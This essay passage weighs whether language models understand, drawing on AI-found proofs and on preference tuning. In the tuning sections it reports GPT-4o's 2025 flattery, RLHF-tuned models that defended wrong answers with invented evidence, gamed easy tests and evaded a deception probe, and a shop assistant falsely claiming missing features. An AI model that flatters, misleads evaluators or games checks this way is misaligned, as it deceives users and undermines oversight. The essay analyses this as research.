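In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) give the fullest account of how a model can state a rule and not follow it. They studied a compressed Qwen model playing games whose rules it had to discover. In one game, the player must change a key's shape, colour and orientation to match a goal. At the start of the third level, the model detected the new colour-changing tile in all four recorded plays, and in one it labelled the tile a "color wheel". In three of the four plays, it then walked to the goal with a key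 of the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven people whose games the researchers replayed used the colour tile before the tile that turns the key.

This model was small, and none of these studies gives a rate comparable to the 2025 figures. They support only the conclusion that some 2026 models can still state a rule and then break it, especially when the task is new to them.

### People's mistakes and models' mistakes

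Defenders of language models often reply that people make mistakes like these too. Many people would accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", because the conclusion is true. Fewer would accept it with "cats" in place of "roses", although the two arguments have the same invalid form.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen and Dasgupta (2022) compared people and models on such arguments and on two other logic tasks, including the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Both people and models answered more accurately when the content of a problem supported the correct inference. Anyone who treats this bias as proof that models don't reason would have to conclude the same about people.

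But the reply doesn't address the argument of Mancoridis and colleagues, which is about mistakes that people don't make. If models misunderstood things only in the ways people do, human exams would work on models too. The findings on logic therefore give some support to using human logic tests on models.

*Humanity's First Exam* provides evidence on the other side. On the candidate questions, people scored lowest on mathematics and rule-following, at 76 percent, and highest on vision, at 84 percent. Models showed the opposite pattern on the final exam, scoring 98 percent on mathematics and 83 percent on vision. Kelly and colleagues had looked for questions that models fail, which may exaggerate the difference but doesn't easily explain why the order reversed. Melanie Mitchell has called AI a form of "alien intelligence" in Quanta Magazine, and recommends studying it with methods that psychologists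 developed for babies and animals.

People were not very reliable on this exam either. On the questions in the final version, individuals were right 90.8 percent of the time, even though the researchers had discarded every question that fewer than three out of four people solved. Asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. Nobody tested whether people could answer 16 related questions in a row correctly. If their errors were independent, which they probably aren't, people would manage it about 21 percent of the time. The models' 86 percent is therefore no evidence that the models are less consistent than people.

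### Competence or performance

If something other than the ability in question caused an error, the error counts against the model's performance but not its ability. The best way to show this is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the error disappears. The Hanoi failures mostly fit this pattern, because the models could produce the right moves when they no longer had to list them by hand. Some text errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are also clearly slips. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by small models, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer.

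Repeating the task is another useful check. Aioanei and colleagues restored failed games, along with the conversation, to a point before the failure and let the model continue with no extra help. It completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts. A single attempt is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do something, or that it can do it reliably.

An error counts against competence when it recurs under easy conditions and matches what a shortcut would produce. For example, a model may give the textbook answer to a riddle in which a key detail has been changed. The conditions are easy because the answer is short and the changed detail is in the question. If the model answers correctly once someone points out the change, it was able to solve the new riddle but not to notice the change on its own, and noticing such details is a large part of understanding a question.

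Without such tests, someone who claims that a model understands a concept could use the distinction to explain away any failure, by supposing that some obstacle blocked a hidden ability. They should have to name the obstacle and predict how the model will perform without it.

GPT-4o's rhyme is a harder case. The model could define ABAB and identify "out" and "soft" as words that don't rhyme, but it didn't combine the two when it chose a word. On a model-based account, this resembles Chen and colleagues' example of a person whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it. On an ability-based account, using the rhyme scheme is a large part of understanding it. One bad rhyme would be a slip on either account. But GPT-4o's judgments also contradicted its own examples about a third of the time, on short tasks with clear instructions, which is too often to blame on performance errors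 alone.

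## Machine-found proofs: whether performance alone can show understanding

If a mistake as simple as GPT-4o's rhyme counts against understanding, an impressive success should presumably count in favour of it. In November 2026, AI systems proved two statements that mathematicians had failed for years to prove, one of them since 1859. The systems can't have memorised these proofs, because nobody had written them. This makes the two results much better than an exam for testing whether performance alone can show understanding.

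### A theorem about random data

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns when quantum computers can far outperform ordinary ones. In *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, Swayne (2026) compares a computer's input to a row of closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1. An ordinary computer opens one box at a time. A quantum computer can interact with several boxes at once, although it doesn't learn everything inside them. If the contents follow a hidden pattern, the quantum computer may need exponentially fewer steps. Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers exploits a repeating pattern.

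Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could have the same advantage on random contents, which almost never have such a pattern. They showed that for yes-or-no questions it could not, if the conjecture, a statement about polynomials, is true.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence, describes such a polynomial as a dial wired to on-off switches. Each switch is one bit of the input. The dial reads between 0 and 1 and gives the probability that the quantum computer answers yes. The startup's example has four switches:

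f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a switch is the squared change in the dial when someone flips it, averaged over all the settings. Switch 4 always moves the dial by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switch 3 has an influence of 0.01. Switches 1 and 2 have 0.02 each, because each matters only when the other is on. The conjecture is that some switch always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many switches there are. Here v is the variance of the dial's reading, and d is the largest number of switches that act together in one term. That number is at most twice the number of looks the quantum computer takes.

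An ordinary computer can use this to imitate a quantum one. It reads the most influential switch, works out how the dial behaves with that switch fixed, and repeats. In the example, reading switch 4 is enough to tell whether the dial is between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9. When no influential switch is left, the dial's value can hardly vary, so the computer can stop. The number of switches it has to read grows only as a fixed power of the number of looks the quantum computer takes. This works for most inputs, but not all, and it counts looks at the data rather than total computing time. Shor's method is unaffected because it depends on a pattern.

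### Three days, and then the readers

People had tried hard to prove the conjecture. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson recalled getting Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, to spend an hour or two on it. Aaronson was writing to welcome a 19-page proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, which looked clear and approachable but turned out to be wrong.

Physical Superintelligence used its own research system, which ran several copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day of the run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, accepted it. The company then gave the system related open problems, and while working on them the system improved the original result twice.

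Anyone who wants to credit the model with understanding has to separate it from the rest of this system. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he didn't know what role the company's software had played compared with the model it ran.

Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, read the machine's proof and wrote an exposition of it for experts. They told the company that the proof draws on and extends several lines of earlier work, "brought together in a rather magical way". When Aaronson announced the proof of his conjecture to his readers, he had not yet understood it. He believed it because Lean had accepted it and other people had understood it.

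### Seventeen million lines

Two weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by counting primes. If every whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, there would be about 78,600 primes below a million, close to the actual count of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate for primes up to n never grows much faster than the square root of n.

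Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

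The statement ends by looking forward to the work that will explain the proof's new ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three AI-assisted proofs announced that day from most to least "digested". The first had a paper that people could read, the second had one that still needed proper writing, and the Riemann proof came last.

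### What a correct proof shows

Lean applies fixed rules to symbols, much like the man in Searle's room. It doesn't understand number theory, and a proof can pass every check without anybody understanding it. *After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), therefore distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which lets mathematicians grasp why a statement is true and use the ideas elsewhere. The Riemann proof is so far only logical, while the 2019 attempt on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was intelligible despite being logically unsound.

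De Toffoli and Duede point out that logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because no person could write an enormously complicated proof without first grasping some of its main ideas. Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and that they lose value as a proxy when a machine can generate them without it. Mancoridis and colleagues made a similar point about exams. A person's proof is good evidence that the person understands something, but whether a machine's proof is equally good evidence depends on how else the machine could have produced it.

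Another way would be blind search, in which a program generates every possible string of symbols and runs each through Lean until one passes. But 50 symbols can form about 10^1,700 strings of just 1,000 characters, so the program would never find even a short proof. A system that finds a long proof in three days must be selecting promising ideas from many useless ones. When a mathematician does this, other mathematicians take it as a sign of understanding.

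Automatic checking weakens the inference from performance to understanding for a machine. A system that can test its attempts can succeed even if nearly all of them are wrong, so it may need much less judgement than a person would. But checking only filters out bad attempts. The idea that probability might help with a question about polynomials had to come from some part of the system other than Lean.

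Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided this work on the Riemann hypothesis. He had a new and simple argument in a toy setting, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding case in the real problem. Then, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His example concerns an earlier proof of a related theorem, which relies on a quantity called multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. He and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X theta lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

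Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and his account is exuberant, but he says openly that he had not mastered much of the mathematics when he published. He calls Claude the expert on those parts. If that is accurate, his understanding can't explain the whole proof. But he supplied the toy argument and chose the direction, so the proof is more directly evidence about Alpöge and Claude working together than about Claude alone.

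### Explaining the proof

A mathematician who understands a proof can usually explain it as well as write it down. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at minimum explain what they did, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She presents this as a duty to other mathematicians and accuses OpenAI of neglecting it in the hundreds of results it released in October. Asking for such an explanation would also be a good test of understanding, because a system that found a proof by trying combinations of familiar techniques until one passed might not know which step mattered.

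The evidence on this is less favorable to the machines. Claude's written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than one half must be either more or less than one half. A person who understood the argument would know that readers don't need to be told this. However, a document meant to contain every detail will include many obvious ones, so the task may be partly responsible.

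In another case, OpenAI published a written argument and a Lean proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the written argument doesn't correspond to the Lean proof. Similarly, Claude described adding 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method after using a different one. The mismatch doesn't make the Lean proof any less correct, but it's a reason not to treat the text beside a proof as evidence that the system understood it.

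Models seem to be better at finding faults in other people's arguments. On the day Alpöge published, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of various AI models. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Finding an error in an unfamiliar argument of that length is hard to do from surface features. West and colleagues saw GPT-4 fail at this sort of task in 2023, when it usually missed subtle mistakes in short summaries.

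### Judging machines as people judge each other

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, had already argued in February that performance should decide the question. (They are a different team from the one behind LOOK-UP and EQUATION.) *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, their comment in the journal *Nature*, concludes that it does. That conclusion is about general intelligence, but the argument applies to understanding too. When people assess each other, they wrote in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they "do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". People infer it from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving. They argue that no single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates until understanding is the best explanation.

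The four argue that machines should be held to the same standard. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they consider. The lowest is adequate conversation, at the level of a Turing test. The next is expert work, such as a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad or doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. The four held that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that people credit each other with intelligence on less evidence. They regard demands for a body, independent goals or freedom from error as double standards, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and everybody has false memories.

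They give a similar answer to the "stochastic parrot" objection, which they take to be that models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. On this reading, success on new problems counts against the objection. The evidence against it has become much stronger since February, because the two November proofs solved problems that everyone who tried had failed to solve.

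Aaronson's title about stochastic parrots proving the Riemann hypothesis was a joke, although he had to add a note for readers who thought he was insulting the models. The joke works against people who expected the models to fail at new mathematics, but it doesn't address Bender's original claim that the models produce text without reference to meaning. Number theory is a poor test of that claim, because whether a theorem follows from its axioms doesn't depend on what anybody means by it.

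The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, accepted that people infer intelligence in each other as the best explanation of behaviour but denied that the same inference works for language models. An inference to the best explanation has to use all the available evidence, and people know much more about a human speaker than what the speaker says. They know that the speaker has a human brain and, usually, that nobody is feeding the speaker answers by phone. Maudlin compared this to a shopper who can normally tell from a quick look that an apple grew on a tree, but not after learning that many people have been working to make convincing fakes. Engineers built language models from human text, so human-sounding text from them is weaker evidence of intelligence than it would be from a person, or even from an alien that had evolved. Maudlin also cited the giant lookup table as proof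 that good output alone can never be sufficient.

Maudlin seems right that a person and a model are not two identical black boxes, and that treating them differently isn't automatically prejudice. But how much our background knowledge about them matters depends on what needs explaining. A sympathetic chat is weak evidence of understanding, because the training data are full of sympathetic chats to imitate. Imitation does much less to explain a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, since there was no correct proof to imitate, and a lookup table would need somebody to have filled in the answer. Maudlin could reply that the machine still found the proof in a different way than a person would. That may well be true, but it counts against understanding only if understanding has to work the way it does in people.

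Another weakness in the *Nature* argument is that it defines some of the disputed terms by performance. Ali Hasan, a commenter on Daily Nous, pointed to its claim that having a world model takes only "the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". By that definition, Othello-GPT's answers would be enough to show whether it has a model of the board, without probes or interventions. The definition is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks a world model is an internal structure.

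### Understanding for people

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians wrote much more about whether people understood the new proofs than about whether the machines did. Aaronson expects his colleagues to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Tao had suggested in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (October 2026) that mathematicians look for ways to use AI to enhance human understanding rather than replace it.

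Stuart (2025) discusses the possibility that AI can promote scientific understanding without having any, as a telescope does. The exposition by Blanc and the others is a good example, because four people now understand why the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is true, whatever went on inside the system that found the proof. But unlike a telescope, the system did some of the work that usually requires understanding, so the comparison can't show that the system had none.

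### What follows on each account

On an ability-based account, the proofs are strong evidence of understanding, but only of particular topics. A suitable range of tasks for testing that understanding would include finding a proof, strengthening the result, explaining its main idea and noticing when a small change makes it false. The system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture did strengthen its result. The proofs don't show that a model understands everything else it writes about, since even leading models still make consistent mistakes on questions that people find easy. Someone who accepts this account but denies that the system understood anything about the conjecture should be able to name a task it would fail.

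On a model-based account, the answer is less definite. LOOK-UP's score was misleading because a table of observations could produce it, but no table could have produced these proofs. Dr Decode, who wanted to see the right internal workings, should therefore accept that the systems contain some more compact structure. But a correct proof doesn't show whether that structure is a grasp of the principles involved, like the clock-arithmetic network's use of angles, or a vast set of local rules about which move tends to help in which kind of argument, closer to the way Othello-GPT computes its board.

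These results may seem to challenge people who require grounding more than they do. Those people might grant that a system can learn "prime number" from text alone, so success with primes is little evidence that a model knows what "rope" refers to. People who require experience have no reason to change their minds, and neither does anyone persuaded by Searle. The man in Searle's room, given a suitable rule book and enough time, could write out all 17 million lines without learning what a prime number is.

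## The GPT-4o flattery episode: what tuning on human preferences adds

The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how convincing it sounds. Most questions people ask chatbots have no such checker, so developers train the models partly on what people think of the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' reactions more weight in this training, and ChatGPT began to flatter people. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

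Preference tuning matters to the dispute over understanding because it trains a model for something other than predicting text. On one view, this first connects the model's words with the world, while on another it mostly teaches the model to seem right. The GPT-4o episode is a clear example of a model learning to seem right, but it doesn't show that tuning never does anything better.

### The update and its withdrawal

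OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without giving better answers.

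On Sunday night, OpenAI's engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI explained the mistake twice. On 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave a more specific explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

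OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy, and the experts hadn't been specifically asked to look for it. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the experts' doubts. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new training signal, so a model trained to win approval would do well on it.

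OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, and neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The explanation is still plausible, given how preference tuning works.

### How comparisons become scores

In preference tuning, the reward model learns to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula turns the two scores into a probability:

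P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a 69 percent chance that a rater will prefer A. This is the same formula that turned BERT's scores for two warrants into probabilities. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the score of the answer the rater chose relative to the other answer's score. The formula has no term for truth, so whether an answer is true affects the scores only through the raters' choices.

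Engineers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. For each answer that the model writes, training tries to increase:

r(answer) − β × log(p_new(answer) / p_old(answer))

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gave the answer before tuning and gives it now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model can find strange text that happens to score well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, mention a summarising model that learned to please an automatic scoring formula with barely readable summaries. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of tuning.)

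In an invented example, a tenant pastes in a long contract and asks whether she can leave early. Answer A is right: "Probably not before June, though clause 14 is hard to interpret." Answer B is wrong: "Yes. Clause 14 lets you leave with a month's notice." Of 100 raters, 30 read the clause and choose A. The other 70 judge by tone, and 56 of them choose B. The raters therefore prefer the wrong answer by 56 to 44, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score it about 0.24 higher.

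Suppose the language model originally wrote A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(0.24/β). The model would then write B 46 percent of the time with a fairly strong penalty (β = 1) and 88 percent of the time with a weak one (β = 0.1). A slim majority among the raters can therefore become a large majority in the model's outputs, even though the reward model captures people's preferences accurately.

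Real raters do have such weaknesses. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Users may be more susceptible than hired raters, because a user giving a thumbs-up may be judging praise of their own business plan, while a hired rater compares two answers to somebody else's question.

The balance between signals matters too. OpenAI gave no numbers, so take an invented example in which a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the main signal but 1.0 higher on user feedback. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and user feedback has 20 percent, the honest answer wins by 0.2. If the split is 60 to 40, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. Adding a useful signal could therefore reverse a model's behaviour without anyone intending it.

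### Tuning as a link to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that preference tuning can give a model's words a meaning that doesn't depend on readers. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, and think that only referential grounding answers the complaint that a language model just relates symbols to other symbols. Referential grounding is whatever makes the word "Paris", or a map of Paris, about the city. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

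According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying it. They think language models easily meet the first condition, because people wrote the training text in response to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

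The function condition is harder to meet. Like Beckmann and Queloz, they hold that a state gets its function from the effects it was selected for. A heart's function is to pump blood, for example, because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive. Pretraining selects internal states because they help predict the next token, and an error at that task is an error about text. The philosopher Patrick Butlin therefore doubted that such training could give a state the function of representing anything other than text.

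Preference tuning adds a different standard, because developers ask for factually accurate answers, among other things, and whether a statement about uranium is accurate depends on uranium. If an internal state helps the model give true answers because it carries information about uranium, and tuning keeps it for that reason, then carrying that information becomes its function. The state can then be wrong about uranium, which is a requirement for representing it. It can have this function even if the model is usually wrong, just as an animal's predator detector can have the function of detecting predators even if most of its alarms are false.

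This account makes a network's training history essential to whether its internal states represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network that has never been trained but whose random starting weights happen to match those of a finished chatbot. It would write the same answers, but they say its internal states would represent nothing. On an ability-based account of understanding, the two networks understand the same things. The argument from tuning is therefore an answer to people who already think that a representation needs the right causal history, and those who don't may find it unnecessary.

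The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that tuning is marginal. Pretraining makes language models impressive, Grindrod argued, so it would be odd if tuning determined whether they mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and being meaningful are separate matters, since simple organisms can have states that represent things while a complex system might have none. This seems right. They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone may be enough in restricted domains such as board games, with Othello-GPT as their main example.

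If they are right, images and robot bodies matter less than many critics suppose. A model that learns from pictures may still learn only pixel patterns, and a language model that sends commands to a robot gains nothing unless its training includes the results of the robot's actions. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that some newer robot systems learn from the results of their actions, which makes them better candidates.

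Coelho Mollo and Millière say that none of this shows that a model understands anything. Some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges, but nobody thinks they understand edges. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the argument achieves then. The argument would at least remove one reason for denying understanding, because a critic could no longer say that a model trained on text has nothing to connect its words with things.

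### Accuracy or approval

Their argument assumes that tuning selects for accuracy. Raters can't reward accuracy directly, however. They reward what they judge to be accurate.

Millière and Buckner illustrate a similar problem with a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. Whether the state is wrong about a bee depends on what evolution selected it to detect. Similarly, an internal state in a tuned model might have survived training because it tracked the facts about uranium, or because it tracked what raters would accept about uranium. The difference has no practical effect as long as raters accept only true answers, but if they approve of a false answer, training rewards it.

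Raters are part of the world, so even a flattering model's internal states might represent something outside language, namely what people like to hear. Such a model would satisfy Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions with respect to its audience, but not with respect to a topic such as uranium.

Wojciech Kryszak raised a related doubt in a comment on the blog post. He wrote that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide behaviour successfully, and that in both cases a human judges the success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the comparison, since they allow very simple systems to have states with content. But it matters that a human is the judge, because the content can only be as good as the judgement that selected it.

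### Persuading raters without being right

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary tuning makes models more accurate or only more convincing. In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to decide within three minutes which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after tuning.

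For the reading task, the researchers tuned the model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences users expressed on a public site for comparing chatbots. The table shows the effect on the evaluators' judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
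|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The tuned reading model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and arguments that were consistent but untrue. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common errors people look for.

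No one had asked the models to mislead anybody. The researchers also tried a probe that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models. A probe that detects planned deception may therefore miss a model that has drifted towards whatever evaluators accept.

The experiment used two older models with about 7 billion weights each, far fewer than GPT-3, and a larger model might have improved its score more easily by getting the answers right. The time limits also made the raters likely to make mistakes. People who rate answers for a living are often in a hurry too, which makes this less of a weakness, but the figures don't apply to careful readers. The experiment shows that tuning can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, but not how often this happens in current chatbots.

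### The charge of indifference to truth

Some critics call the result "bullshit," which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Liars, by contrast, have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 paper by Hicks and others that applied the idea to language models. That paper distinguished "soft" bullshit, which is mere indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing.

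The soft charge fits pretraining well, since pretraining rewards the likely next word whether or not the sentence is true. Whether it fits a tuned model depends on what tuning selected for. The hard charge seems to require intentions, which some critics who use the word "bullshit" avoid attributing to the model. Bergstrom and Ogbunu attribute the intent to the model's designers. Liang and colleagues instead treat the model as an agent with an "effective" intent and belief that researchers can measure.

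Their Bullshit Index compares what a model says with what it seems to believe:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

For each statement, p is the probability the model assigns to it being true when asked a multiple-choice question, and y is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. r is the correlation between p and y, not a reward score. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it denies the first two and asserts the others, the correlation is −0.99 but the index is still 0.01, because a consistent liar is not indifferent to the truth. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, the index is 1.

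The researchers tested small Llama models in a simulated shop, before and after tuning them for customers' immediate satisfaction. A customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant had information about the cheapest product. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

| Assistant's information | Said the product had the feature, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
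| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Tuning made the assistant recommend features that it had good reason to think were missing. When the researchers asked it about the product separately, they found that tuning had not confused its answers nearly as much as its sales claims. They conclude that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth more than ignorant of it.

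This test is close to a worst case, because the training rewarded pleasing a customer who could see only the price. The measure of belief is also open to question. Millière and Buckner report an objection by Keeling and Street, who argue that the probability of a piece of text is not a degree of confidence in what the text says, and that nobody can reliably convert one into the other. The before-and-after comparison of the claims is more secure because it doesn't depend on that measure.

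The shop experiment is also a problem for critics who argue that a model understands nothing because it is indifferent to truth. A car dealer who hides a fault may understand the car well. If the tuned assistant still has the information about the missing feature but doesn't report it, its words are a poor guide to what it represents, but the representation may be intact. Critics can't consistently claim both that the model has no beliefs and that it ignores the beliefs it has.

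Someone with an ability-based account has more reason to worry, since understanding a product would partly consist of giving correct answers about it. But the model gave better answers when asked separately than it did in the sales conversation, so the failure may be more one of performance than of competence. Liang and colleagues also tested for paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, as when an assistant praises an investment fund's past returns and leaves out the high risk. Raters who checked only whether each sentence was true would approve of that answer, so even successful selection for accuracy would not be enough to make a model honest.

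### What the raters can check

The tenant's contract example helps explain how tuning can favor either right or wrong answers. When 30 of the 100 raters read clause 14, the wrong answer won. If 60 read it and the others behaved as before, the right answer would win by 68 to 32, and tuning would make the model write it almost every time. The right answer wins when more than three raters in eight read the clause. The model and the training method are the same in each case, and only the raters' knowledge differs.

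Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is therefore most convincing for facts that raters know or can look up, such as the capital of Australia, because a state that helps the model please raters then has to track those facts. It is much weaker for a 5,000-token passage that somebody has three minutes to judge. Since the same model handles both, it may have states that represent the world on some topics and mainly represent its raters' expectations on others. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for this by limiting their claim to domains in which tuning has emphasised accuracy.

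Training on answers that a program can check takes human raters out of the scoring, so confident prose can't raise the score. A model that learns from running the programs it writes also gets evidence of what the code does, which Bender and Koller's imaginary model, trained only on Java code, lacked. For code, this is a better argument for grounding than any based on people's preferences.

But an automatic check helps only with what it covers. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, rather than for human ratings. They chose those tests to imitate what hurried evaluators would try, but a correct program had to pass about 34. The model learned to pass the easy tests and still failed at the task, so a weak automatic check can have the same effect as a careless rater. Lean is a very strong check, but it covers only whether a proof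 follows from its axioms, so training against it doesn't connect the word "rope" with actual rope.

Many of the conversations that went wrong in April 2025 had no check of either kind. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Users can give a thumbs-up straight away, though it may take months to learn whether quitting a job was right. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when users like the model. Asking people later whether they are satisfied should help with some advice, because by then they know more about how it turned out.

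## ELIZA, LaMDA and ChatGPT: how fluent answers shape what users believe

A program can make people feel understood without flattering them. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations like a psychotherapist. It followed a short list of rules and was not trained, yet some users were very hard to convince that it wasn't human.

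Users of a chatbot may believe that it is conscious, that it understands them, or that its answer is right. Fluent text encourages all three beliefs, and people often infer one from another. But a machine could give right answers without being conscious, or understand a question and still get it wrong, so evidence for one belief may not support the others.

### ELIZA's rules

ELIZA looked for keywords in whatever the user typed. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how it turned them into replies. Suppose a user wrote, "You are very helpful." ELIZA swapped "you" for "I", which gave "I are very helpful", and then tried the templates for that keyword until one fitted:

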